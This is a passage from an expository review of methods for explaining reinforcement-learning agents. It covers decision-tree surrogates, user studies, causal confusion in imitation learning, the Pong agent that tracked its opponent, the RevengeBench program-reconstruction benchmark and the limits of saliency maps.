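CART chooses one split at a time, so when a small tree does badly, the cause may be the algorithm rather than the size limit. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, separated these two explanations on 13 small tasks. They described each task and the tree as a single optimisation problem, with yes-or-no variables for the feature and threshold in each test and the action in each leaf. A solver then searched for the tree with the highest return. Given enough time, it can prove that no better tree of that size exists, and it did so within two hours on seven of the tasks. The method needs a complete description of the environment, and the largest task had only 2,424 states.

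The trees had a maximum depth of three, so each had at most seven tests and eight leaves. Vos and Verwer scored them on a scale where 0 is the return of random actions and 1 is the return of the best policy of any size. The trees scored close to 1 on eight tasks. For comparison, Vos and Verwer used VIPER to extract trees of the same depth from an optimal policy.

| Task | VIPER | Direct optimisation |
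|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

XOR is an artificial task designed to defeat algorithms that choose one split at a time. On tic-tac-toe, the largest task, the solver ran out of time before finding a good tree.

A different problem arises in the frozen lake, where the player crosses a slippery grid and tries to avoid holes. The optimal policy often passes through the right side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy the policy's actions there. But the small tree could not imitate the policy well enough to reach the right side, and it fell into holes on the left. The directly optimised tree used its leaves for the route it actually took.

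VIPER's leaves for the right side help explain the agent because they describe places it visits. Vos and Verwer regard those leaves as wasted, which they are if the tree is used to cross the lake. The tree with the higher return describes a route designed for a seven-test policy. A good small tree shows that the task has a simple solution, but the agent may be using a more complicated one.

An exact copy of a policy can be much larger than a tree that only matches its return. In one of their tasks, which involved moving a robot through a 5 × 5 × 5 space, a tool called dtcontrol needed 68 tests to copy an optimal policy exactly, while a tree with seven tests earned the same return. A better algorithm might have found a shorter exact copy, but many of the extra tests probably reproduce choices that don't affect the return.

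### Short trees with unnamed inputs

A small tree explains little if its inputs have no meaning, as with the 16 unnamed features of the Ms. Pac-Man tree in the first section. The three-test path in that example ends at a leaf where the agent took the same action in 99.7% of 76,141 recorded states, but the path is still uninformative because it tests unnamed features.

Qian and colleagues asked a language model to explain this path in ordinary prose. The language model only restated the three comparisons, because it received the same unnamed numbers.

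A concept-based surrogate avoids this by using inputs that people already have names for. INTERPRETER uses the coordinates of objects such as the ball and the paddles, which another program reads from the game's memory, rather than the screen image. Its tests can also use the difference between two coordinates, which often corresponds to a distance. On six of eight Atari games, INTERPRETER's programs matched or exceeded the scores of the networks they imitated, using at most 64 nodes. Trees that tested one coordinate at a time scored far lower, even with many nodes.

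Choosing suitable inputs may do more to keep a tree small than choosing which states to emphasise. At any given size, VIPER's weighting made little difference to INTERPRETER's scores on Atari Pong, whereas Bastani and colleagues had found that it made trees much smaller on their own version of the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that using differences between coordinates may partly explain the discrepancy.

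Feature names also help readers notice problems. In a simple INTERPRETER program for Pong, one of the six tests used the opponent's vertical position where a person would expect the ball's. The test would not have looked strange if that input had been labeled "feature 9".

Farooq and Iqbal found that well-chosen inputs can improve fidelity too. At the same depth of 15, trees that received the drones' 14 raw observations matched the networks in 78.2% of states. Adding distances and other spatial features raised this to 89.4%, then information about messages raised it to 94.7% and facts about the task to 97.9%. Part of the gain probably comes from the messages themselves, which influence the networks but are missing from the raw observations. However, each message is one of 128 codes whose use the drones learned in training, so a test for one is no more readable than a test on an unnamed feature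 until someone works out what the code means.

Translating the agent's inputs into named concepts can also lose information. In Seaquest, the submarine has a limited oxygen supply. If the list of objects leaves out the oxygen bar, a surrogate of any size will fail to explain why the agent comes up for air. The maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man cause a similar problem, because object detectors may treat them as background.

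Even a small surrogate with named inputs may not give a clear rule. In one experiment, INTERPRETER imitated a human expert's policy for fertilising maize in a simulator and matched every decision. The expert's rule was to apply amounts of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The surrogate is much harder to understand. It has five tests, each of which subtracts another quantity, such as days since planting or grain weight, from a figure for nitrogen.

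### Tests with people

Qian and Zhao tested a tree for Ms. Pac-Man on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. In each of four trials, participants saw a game state and the tree, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded accuracy and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues used the same design for ReShap with 50 participants. Both papers conclude that people can understand the surrogates.

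Good results on this task would show that people can follow a path in Qian and Zhao's tree, which is the most basic form of simulatability and narrower than understanding. At the top of the tree, a participant has to decide whether feature 12 is above 14,173.283. Anyone who can compare two numbers can do this without knowing what feature 12 is or that the game has ghosts.

They would not show that people can predict the agent, because the correct answer in each trial was the tree's action. If a tree agrees with its agent in 80% of states, someone who follows the tree perfectly will still be wrong about the agent in the other 20%. The trust ratings have a similar weakness, because high trust is desirable only if it is warranted, and participants could not tell from the four trials how often the tree matched the agent.

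The second study also probably did not test ReShap's own tree. Its questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. Qian and Zhao's earlier tree uses these three features, with thresholds on the same scale. The example path from the ReShap tree instead uses features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of about 20 or less.

In the INTERPRETER study, nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods on how easily they could see which features mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it chose the right action for the right reasons. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings on all three. The ratings are useful evidence of what specialists like to read, but a person can find a program clear and still misjudge what it will do. Kohler and colleagues describe the study as limited and recommend testing people outside machine learning.

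*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the format of an explanation matters. In its system, a person describes a policy in everyday language, a neural network translates the description into a decision tree, and reinforcement learning then improves the tree. The system presents the final policy as a tree, text or a program. In one task, the policy drives a taxi and chooses between a city, where there may be traffic, and a village, where it may have to wait for passengers. In the other, it must drive safely and quickly on a three-lane highway.

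Tambwekar and colleagues measured both how usable people found each format and how well they could apply it. This is a clear improvement on trust ratings, because the format people like best may not be the one that helps them most. They conclude that both trees and text are needed and that explanations should be adapted to the reader.

However, the study avoids the main difficulty with surrogates, because its agent was already a tree during training. The researchers only had to convert its soft tests, like those in POETREE, into yes-or-no tests. The results are therefore evidence about ways to present a small policy, but not about what readers lose when a small tree stands in for a large network.

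To test that loss, researchers could show people new situations and ask them what the agent will do, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with anchors for classifiers. The situations should include some where the surrogate is wrong. A second group should predict the agent's actions in the same situations after only watching the agent, without seeing the surrogate.

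## Can a surrogate choose the same actions for different reasons?

A surrogate can predict every recorded action of an agent and still be wrong about why the agent acted. Suppose a driving agent's records all come from a town where stop signs stand at every junction and nowhere else. The agent always stops there. It may be responding to the sign or to the junction, and the records can't show which.

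### Features that always occur together

Only two of the four possible combinations of the two features occur in the town, so four rules fit the records equally well.

| Rule | Sign and junction | Neither | Sign only | Junction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at signs | stop | go | stop | go |
| Stop at junctions | stop | go | go | stop |
| Stop at either | stop | go | stop | stop |
| Stop only at both | stop | go | go | go |

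Each rule has a fidelity of 100% in the town, and more records from the same town would not change that. The rules could be distinguished by observing the agent at a temporary stop sign in the middle of a road or at a junction without a sign.

The number of rules that fit the records grows very quickly with the number of features. Suppose there are n yes-or-no features and two possible actions, and the records contain m of the 2ⁿ combinations of features. Then 2^(2ⁿ − m) rules match the records perfectly. For ten features and 100 recorded combinations, that is 2⁹²⁴ rules. Preferring simple rules eliminates most of them, but "stop at signs" and "stop at junctions" are equally simple.

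Both of these tests split the examples perfectly, so a tree-growing algorithm such as CART scores them equally. Its choice may depend on the order of the columns or on a random number, and the finished tree doesn't show that another feature would have done just as well. DAgger doesn't help, because the surrogate drives in the same town and never reaches a state where the features differ.

Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) demonstrates it for policies. The researchers cloned several policies from the same expert's data and verified that they behaved identically on the task despite differing internally. When conditions changed, combining such policies could work better than using one alone. This suggests that policies that behave identically on the original task can behave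 differently on a new one.

### A doctor who trusts a test too much

Hidden beliefs cause the same problem as inseparable features. Hüyük and colleagues repeated their simulation of a doctor who tests patients until confident of a diagnosis, but this time the doctor misjudges how often sick patients test negative. Half of the patients are sick. The test is negative 60% of the time for healthy patients and 40% of the time for sick patients, but the doctor thinks the figure for sick patients is 20%.

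The researchers compared INTERPOLE, which fits the doctor's beliefs and actions together, with a method that first estimates the test's real error rates and then fits the doctor's decision boundary. Both predicted that the doctor would tend to declare a patient healthy after two negative results. But INTERPOLE correctly estimated the doctor's confidence threshold at about 90%, while the other method estimated it at about 70%.

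The difference comes from how much each model thinks the doctor learns from a negative result. Starting from an even chance, the probability that the patient is healthy after two negative results is

- 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 90% with the doctor's figures, and
- 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 69% with the true ones.

The gap would be smaller for a better test. If healthy patients tested negative 90% of the time, the two figures would be about 95% and 84%.

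The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. About 31% of the patients with two negative results are sick. If the doctor's threshold is 70%, the doctor knowingly accepts a risk of that size and should be more cautious. If the threshold is 90%, the doctor is fairly cautious but needs to learn the test's true error rate.

Longer records can distinguish these explanations, which imply different responses to mixed results. In the doctor's view, a negative result triples the odds that the patient is healthy and a positive one halves them. With the true figures, a negative result multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a positive one divides them by 1.5, so one of each cancels out. If a patient's results alternate, starting with a negative, the doctor's confidence rises overall and passes 90% at the seventh test. A doctor with accurate figures and a 70% threshold would never stop, because confidence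 would only move between 50% and 60%.

Such cases may partly explain why the method that used the true error rates predicted when the doctor would stop less accurately than INTERPOLE, with an error of 3.80 compared with 2.14. That method's estimates of the doctor's beliefs were also about 22 times further from the truth than INTERPOLE's. But good predictions did not require modeling beliefs, since a recurrent network that doesn't model them had an error of 2.22.

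INTERPOLE also needed to be given the doctor's starting belief to find the right answer. Hüyük and colleagues supplied it because they had found during training that changing that belief could compensate for changing the assumed error rate. For example, a doctor who knows the true error rates but starts 80% sure that each patient is healthy would also be 90% sure after two negative results. Nobody can supply a real doctor's starting belief in this way, so even a model of the right form may end up with the wrong combination of starting belief and error rates.

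### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Sometimes a surrogate relies on a feature that is a by-product of the agent's own action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard can predict braking from the light. It imitates the recorded driving well but drives badly, because it brakes only when the light is already on. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to learn from the road, and it drives well.

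A surrogate can make this mistake and still have high fidelity. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames out of every 200, and the light lags one frame behind the brake. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame after it ends, so its fidelity is 99%. But when this rule controls the car, the car never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

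The researchers reproduced the effect in five tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. For each task they trained two imitators, only one of which was given the expert's previous action as part of its input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. Both imitators had almost no error on held-out recordings. In Pong, the imitator given the previous action predicted the expert's actions slightly better but earned less reward when it played.

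They detected the problem by noticing that more information improved the imitator's predictions but worsened its performance. They also found this pattern in earlier work on driving. In an experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, an imitator that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but had nearly twice as many collisions.

To fix this, they treat each set of features as a hypothesis about what the expert responds to. With n features there are 2ⁿ hypotheses, so they train a single network that can work with any subset. To choose between subsets, they either ask the expert what to do in states where the subsets lead to different actions, or let the network act with different subsets and see which earns the most reward. On the two simplest tasks, both approaches correctly dropped the previous action and kept the features that mattered.

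In principle, asking the expert is better for explanation, because choosing by reward finds features that support good play, which the expert may not be using. But only the reward-based approach worked in the Atari games. The researchers think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward, which is a problem for building a good player but not necessarily for explaining one.

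Later work has found the same kind of error in many forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies imitators that infer the expert's previous action from past observations and repeat it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists further cases, such as driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped. It reports that each case has so far needed its own fix, unless researchers could keep querying the expert, as in DAgger. Some researchers attribute these errors to the change in state distribution when the imitator takes over, rather than to confusion about causes. The two accounts are compatible, since the brake-light rule does no visible harm until the imitator is in control.

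An agent with memory may really use its previous action, so not every surrogate should leave it out. Including it gave Bratko a more sensible account of his student's pole-balancing. Experimenters can test whether an agent uses its previous action by changing that action while keeping everything else the same. If they can't query the agent, they may be able to choose where an episode starts. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use such starts to identify misleading features. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes a feature that influences the expert.

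### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In the brake-light example, only the imitator relied on the wrong feature. But the agent being imitated can also rely on a feature that people would not expect, and then a surrogate that looks sensible gives the wrong explanation of its decisions. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports this in Pong, one of the most studied games in reinforcement learning.

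Their agents receive a list of objects with their positions, and fixed formulas use these to calculate relations such as distances. A small neural network learns to play from these relations, and VIPER then turns the network into a decision tree. The researchers read the tree's path for one state and found that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The tree seemed largely to ignore the ball.

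This happens because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so their vertical positions are 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which the researchers suggest makes the paddle a more reliable guide.

They tested the idea by hiding the opponent, which continued to play normally. Their own agents and ordinary networks that played from screen images both dropped to the level of random play. Yet saliency maps for the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as the next section discusses.

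Hiding a paddle is an imprecise test, since a network may play badly just because it has never seen a screen without one. A second version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it after it returns the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance. Together, these results are strong evidence that the agents used the opponent's position.

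The agents' dependence on seeing the opponent was not visible in ordinary scores. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs and retrained, the new agents averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see it, but the new agents could also play when the opponent was hidden.

Running a surrogate in the normal game would not reveal the problem either. The brake-light rule fails as soon as it controls the car, because the light depends on the imitator's own actions. In Pong, the opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball, so the link between the two holds whoever is playing. A surrogate that followed the ball would match the agent in most states, score well and look more reasonable than the correct explanation. INTERPRETER's Pong program included a test of the opponent's position that looked out of place, but that test may have accurately described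 the network.

Blüml and colleagues looked for similar dependence in other Atari games by making the games easier, for example by stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. They reasoned that an agent that fails at an easier game was probably relying on something other than what the game requires, whereas one that fails at a harder game might only lack skill. People scored higher on 13 of the 15 modified games. The agents' scores usually fell, and even IMPALA, the most robust type of network tested, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the games.

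These results show that such dependence is common, but they are less specific than the Pong finding. A fall in score shows that something in the change mattered to the agent, but not which feature. The agents may also have failed because the modified screens looked unfamiliar.

### Searching for the features an agent uses

Delfosse and colleagues could choose the inputs because they built the agents. An outsider may not know which features an agent calculates from its observations. Bewley and colleagues, who imitated simulated vehicles, tried to learn these features along with the policy.

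They started with eight simple operations, such as finding the next vehicle or junction, reading a position or speed, and subtracting one quantity from another. They combined these into more complex features. For example, to get the distance to the next junction, the program finds the junction ahead, reads its position and the vehicle's, and subtracts one from the other. Allowing up to six levels of combination produced 308 candidate features.

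They then calculated all 308 features for each of 125,000 recorded decisions, grew a tree until every leaf contained only one action, and pruned it in stages. The features left in the pruned tree are a guess at what the agent uses.

The researchers had written the target policies themselves, so they knew that one was a tree with 39 leaves that used six features, all of which were among the candidates. With moderate pruning, the surrogate's accuracy was within 0.25 percentage points of that of a tree given only those six features.

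This shows that the search found features that predict the agent well, but they may not be the six the agent used. Many of the candidates are closely related, so a tree could swap one for another with almost no loss of accuracy. Bewley and colleagues report how many features each tree used but not whether the six correct ones were among them. Their set-up allowed this check, which tests an explanation more directly than accuracy does.

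The recordings needed enough variety for the trees to work on other tracks. Trees trained only on the smallest track worked poorly on the others, probably because that track produced too few arrangements of vehicles. Trees trained only on the largest track worked well elsewhere. More varied traffic should also help identify the features the agent uses, because related features have more chances to take different values. But variety can't separate two features that are linked by the rules of the environment, as in Pong.

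### Reconstructing programs whose code is known

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can recover a hidden program from its behaviour. The benchmark has 75 programs, 15 for each of five games, including poker and a game in which snakes compete for food. Language models wrote the programs for an earlier tournament, and the longest have more than 400 lines of code.

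A language model starts with a simple working program and has five rounds to make it behave like a hidden program. In each round, the model sees the hidden program play 20 games against various opponents. It can also write up to five opponents of its own, called probes, to see how the hidden program reacts. The model can't put the hidden program directly into a chosen state, so it has to write a probe that leads to that state.

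The score is based on action distance, which is 0 when two actions are identical and at most 1. Unlike fidelity, it gives partial credit. In poker, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a smaller error than folding. The recovery score is

recovery = 1 − (best distance in any round) / (distance of the starting program).

If the starting program has a distance of 0.50 and the best reconstruction has 0.14, the recovery is 72%. GPT-5, the best of the twelve models in the main comparison, averaged 72%, and the weakest averaged 34%. Neither figure is necessarily a limit. When GPT-5.5 used a different agent program and more reasoning, its average distance was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for GPT-5. However, the recovery score uses the best round, and for 16% to 55% of the hidden programs, depending on the model, the final reconstruction was worse than an earlier one.

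Four of the models also attempted the task without probes. The table shows their average distances, where lower is better.

| Model | With probes | Observation only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Rahmani and colleagues report an improvement from probing in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but most of the gains are small. Each model had only one attempt at each program in this comparison, and results in three of the five games vary a lot between attempts. Only DeepSeek's gain is large enough to be fairly convincing.

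The gains were small partly because a useful probe is hard to design. GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoided occupied squares and walls so that games would last longer and produce more varied states. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing.

The scoring may also understate what probes reveal, because it compares actions in new games against ordinary opponents, where two similar rules may rarely choose different actions. Suppose a model has inferred that a snake heads for the nearest food, but not whether it tends to move vertically or horizontally when both bring it equally close. A probe that forces many such ties could show which, but if ties occur in 1% of ordinary states, the answer can improve the score only slightly.

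The benchmark scores only behaviour, although each reconstruction could also be compared with the original code. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that different programs can behave almost identically and that a reconstruction may be one of many that fit. A high recovery score is therefore good evidence that a model can predict what the hidden program will do, but weaker evidence that it has found how the program chooses its actions.

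A second experiment gives some indication of how useful the reconstructions are in new situations. Language models tried to write programs that would beat a hidden program. They were given no information about it, a reconstruction of its code, or the real code. All of them won more often with the reconstruction than with nothing, and more often still with the real code. A reconstruction can evidently be useful without being exact, although it misses something that an opponent with the real code can exploit.

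### When is correct prediction enough?

Someone might reply that a behavioural explanation only has to predict what the agent will do. If two rules agree in every situation that will ever arise, it makes no practical difference which one the agent "really" follows. In the town with a sign at every junction, a passenger can rely on either rule.

This reply is right as long as conditions stay the same. But people often ask for reasons because they want to change something, such as a road layout, a medical test or the agent itself. The explanation then has to predict how the agent will act after the change, and a surrogate that has matched only past behaviour may predict this wrongly.

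A better reply is that an explanation should also predict the agent's actions under interventions. Good prediction and correct reasons then largely coincide. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that predicting an expert's response to arbitrary changes in its inputs requires knowing which inputs influence the expert. A surrogate that correctly predicts the driver's response to changes in every input can't be relying on the brake light if the driver isn't.

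A researcher can test this by changing one feature of a state, giving the altered state to both the agent and the surrogate, and comparing their actions. Most changes may not affect the agent's action, so the agreement rate needs a baseline, as ordinary fidelity does. Suppose a surrogate matches the agent in 100 states, and altering those states changes the agent's action in 10 of them. The surrogate will still agree with the agent in 90 even if its own action never changes. The researcher should report agreement on the other 10 separately.

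Changing one feature at a time can also mislead. Suppose the driving agent stops at either a sign or a junction, and a road has both. Removing only one of them makes no difference, so a researcher who tried just those two changes would conclude that neither feature matters. Removing both, or adding each one to an empty road, shows that both do.

The altered situations also have to be ones the agent could plausibly meet. A surrogate for the Pong agent is easier to test with the opponent frozen than with a paddle missing from the screen. With the opponent frozen, a surrogate that follows the ball should keep returning shots that the agent misses, which would show that the surrogate is a wrong explanation of the agent's play.

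*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar requirement into training. The method randomly disturbs an agent's actions, records the effect on its total reward, and fits a simpler causal model that must respond to these disturbances approximately as the original system does. This model explains why a policy succeeds or fails, but not which observations led to a particular action.

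A surrogate that matches the agent's actions on every input may still work differently inside. For example, one program might calculate where a ball will land while another looks up the answer in a table. If the table is complete, changing the inputs won't reveal the difference. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how the agent responds to its surroundings, but it does matter to an engineer who plans to edit the agent's internal workings or train it further.

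The range of interventions therefore has to match the decisions that depend on the explanation. For the simulated doctor, revealing the test's true error rate would be the most informative change. A doctor with a 90% threshold would then wait until a patient had six more negative results than positive ones, since five more would give a confidence of only 88%. A doctor with a 70% threshold who already knew the true rate would continue to stop after two. Old records could help predict which of these would happen if they include enough patients with mixed results, because the two doctors react to such results differently, but not if every patient went home after two negative results.

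## What do saliency maps reveal about an agent's decisions?

A researcher who can query an agent can also alter its raw input. If blurring the ball changes a Pong network's output a lot and blurring the score hardly changes it, the ball probably matters more to that decision. A saliency map displays many such comparisons as a heatmap over the screen. It needs no surrogate or named features, so it is convenient for agents that play from images. But a bright patch shows only that the network is sensitive to something there, and most disputes about saliency maps are about how much more a reader can infer.

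### How the maps are made

Gradient saliency calculates how fast the network's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network covers every pixel, so the method is fast, but it describes only tiny changes. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) show how badly this can fail in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, using a re-creation of the Atari console whose workings they know completely. In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero because the cannon jumps between whole-numbered positions. A map based on that gradient would imply that the joystick does nothing. When they smoothed the jumps, the whole gradient fell on the cannon. This is an extreme case, since a neural network's output usually changes more gradually than a console's.

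Perturbation saliency alters one region of the input image at a time, for example by blurring it or painting it black, and measures how much the agent's output changes. It works with any agent that can be queried. Object saliency does the same for whole objects, such as a ghost or a car. A program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints over it, and records how the estimated value of the agent's action changes.

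Some networks learn how much weight to give each part of the screen, and an attention saliency map displays those weights. The method can't explain an agent that was trained without this mechanism.

### Half the squared change

A widely used perturbation method for agents comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They blur a small region of the screen I by mixing it with a blurred copy A:

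I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A,

where M is highest at the centre of the region and fades towards 0 around it. The saliency of the region is

S = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²,

where z is the list of raw scores that the network gives to the actions before converting them into probabilities.

Suppose the scores for left, right and stay are (2.0, 1.0, 0.0), and blurring the ball changes them to (1.5, 1.2, 0.0). The saliency is ½ × (0.5² + 0.2² + 0²) = 0.145, so the ball appears on the map. Left is still the most likely action, although its probability falls from 67% to 51%.

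The formula can also respond to changes that have no effect on the choice. If blurring another region lowers all three scores by 1, to (1.0, 0.0, −1.0), that region's saliency is 1.5, about ten times the ball's. But the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between the scores.

Greydanus and colleagues' agents also estimate how much reward they will collect, and a separate map shows half the squared change in this estimate. A region can strongly affect the estimate but barely affect the choice of action.

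### Planted hints

The best evidence for these maps comes from a test where the researchers knew what the agent relied on. Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to imitate a strong player in three Atari games. At the top of each frame they added a few "hint" pixels that indicated the player's most likely action. Control networks saw random values in the same place and had to learn from the game itself. Both kinds reached or exceeded human scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly differed, and they highlighted the hint pixels for the networks that had learned to use them.

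The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one network of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Without maps, 15 students thought the hint-reading network had the more robust strategy and 11 chose the control network. After watching the same videos with maps, 8 chose the hint-reading network and 18 chose the control. About two thirds correctly said that the hint-reading network relied mainly on the hint pixels.

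The maps therefore exposed a flaw that neither scores nor videos revealed. Every student saw the maps second, so part of the improvement may come from a second viewing. A more serious limitation is that hint pixels are unusually easy to interpret because they stay in one place and serve one purpose, whereas a paddle or a ball can matter for many reasons. Maier and colleagues point out that the hint pixels are the only case in which the 2018 study verified its maps, and its researchers had planted those pixels themselves.

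Interpreting an ordinary agent is harder. Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent often won with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps showed high saliency on the agent's own paddle and little on the approaching ball, so they concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves. Danesh and colleagues later found that a fixed sequence of button presses was enough to keep a Pong agent's score, which makes this plausible. But Greydanus and colleagues' agent had a memory, and their method blurred only the current frame. If the agent had already worked out the ball's path from earlier frames, blurring the ball would make little difference.

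### Claims without experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers to find out how often researchers test such interpretations. They found 46 claims about Atari agents that relied on saliency maps. Of these 46, 40 tried to explain the agent's behaviour, and only 3 came with direct experimental evidence. One of the three experiments only collected more maps from other games, while the other two changed the game to see how the agent responded. Some claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

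Atrey and colleagues then tested three interpretations on agents trained with A2C. Their software let them edit the game's state, such as a brick's position, and draw the resulting screen.

The first test concerned tunnels in Breakout. Good players often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces above the wall. In one frame, the area around a tunnel was highly salient, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel elsewhere should also be salient. But the tunnel's saliency weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern.

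This is good evidence that the agent doesn't follow a general rule of aiming at tunnels, though it may still aim at tunnels in one familiar place. The researchers measured how the maps changed, not where the agent sent the ball. Counting how often the ball entered the moved tunnel would have been a more direct test.

Another test used Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, perhaps because the agent used it to track its progress along a memorised route. The researchers reset the display to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes altered the agent's rewards, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency stayed about the same as in the normal game.

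The correlations between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The reported figures for gradient saliency were 0.261 to 0.286, and those for blurring were −0.10 to −0.02. Even the highest of these accounts for only about 8% of the variation. (The paper describes all but one of the object-saliency correlations as statistically insignificant, but its own table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This hardly matters, because the correlations are weak and successive moments in a game are not independent.)

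The Amidar maps correctly marked the score as important, since the agent's play depended on it. But the maps looked much the same whether a change to the score did a little harm or a lot, so a reader could not learn from them how the agent used the score.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the agent watched for nearby enemies, since enemies close to the player seemed more salient. Across 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its object saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. When saliency was measured by blurring, all five enemies were slightly more salient when closer in the recorded game, but not consistently so once the researchers moved them.

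Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for establishing explanations. Their results from two games are enough to show that plausible interpretations can fail, though not how often. Greydanus and colleagues' work on Ms. Pac-Man is a good example of exploratory use. Their maps suggested that weak agents were not tracking the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero. The agents therefore had little direct reason to avoid being caught.

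### Screens the game never draws

Part of the problem is that blurring changes the picture without changing the game state, such as the ball's position, the remaining bricks and the score, from which the game draws each screen by fixed rules. No state of Breakout produces a blurred ball beside a sharp paddle, so the network never trained on such a picture and may respond to it unpredictably. A large change in output might mean that the network relied on the ball, or that the blur resembled something else.

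Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring to reduce this problem. A grey square adds new edges and colours, whereas they interpret a blur as adding uncertainty about the ball's position. That aim is reasonable, but the network is not trained to treat a blur as uncertainty.

Editing the game's record avoids impossible screens, but the resulting screens may still be unfamiliar to the agent. For example, an agent that always digs its tunnel on the left may never have seen one on the right.

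### Maps for a single action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object in *Explain Your Move* that earlier saliency maps don't separate a feature's effect on the chosen action from its effect on all the others. In chess, removing White's queen makes nearly every move worse, so the earlier methods mark the queen as salient even when the chosen move has nothing to do with it.

Their method, SARFA, combines two quantities. Δp is how much the probability of the chosen action falls when a feature is removed. K is 1/(1 + D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the removal changes the relative probabilities of the other actions. The saliency is their harmonic mean:

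S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

This saliency is high only if the removal makes the chosen action less likely and leaves the relative probabilities of the other actions roughly unchanged. If we treat the three scores in the earlier example as action values, blurring the ball gives Δp = 0.156, K = 0.996 and a saliency of about 0.27. Lowering all the scores by 1 gives a saliency of 0, which removes the false alarm.

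Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 skilled chess players, who tried to solve 15 puzzles. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Object saliency | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

Players solved fewer puzzles with maps from either of the older methods than with no map, so a misleading map can be worse than none. The study shows that SARFA highlights the pieces that matter for the best move, but this is only indirect evidence of how Stockfish found that move.

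*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) provides more direct support for focusing on one action. Huber and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects the network's decision should then change a lot. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' formula depended little on the output layer, although that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. When Huber and colleagues kept the blurring but measured only the chosen action's score, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer.

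### Masks trained to preserve the action

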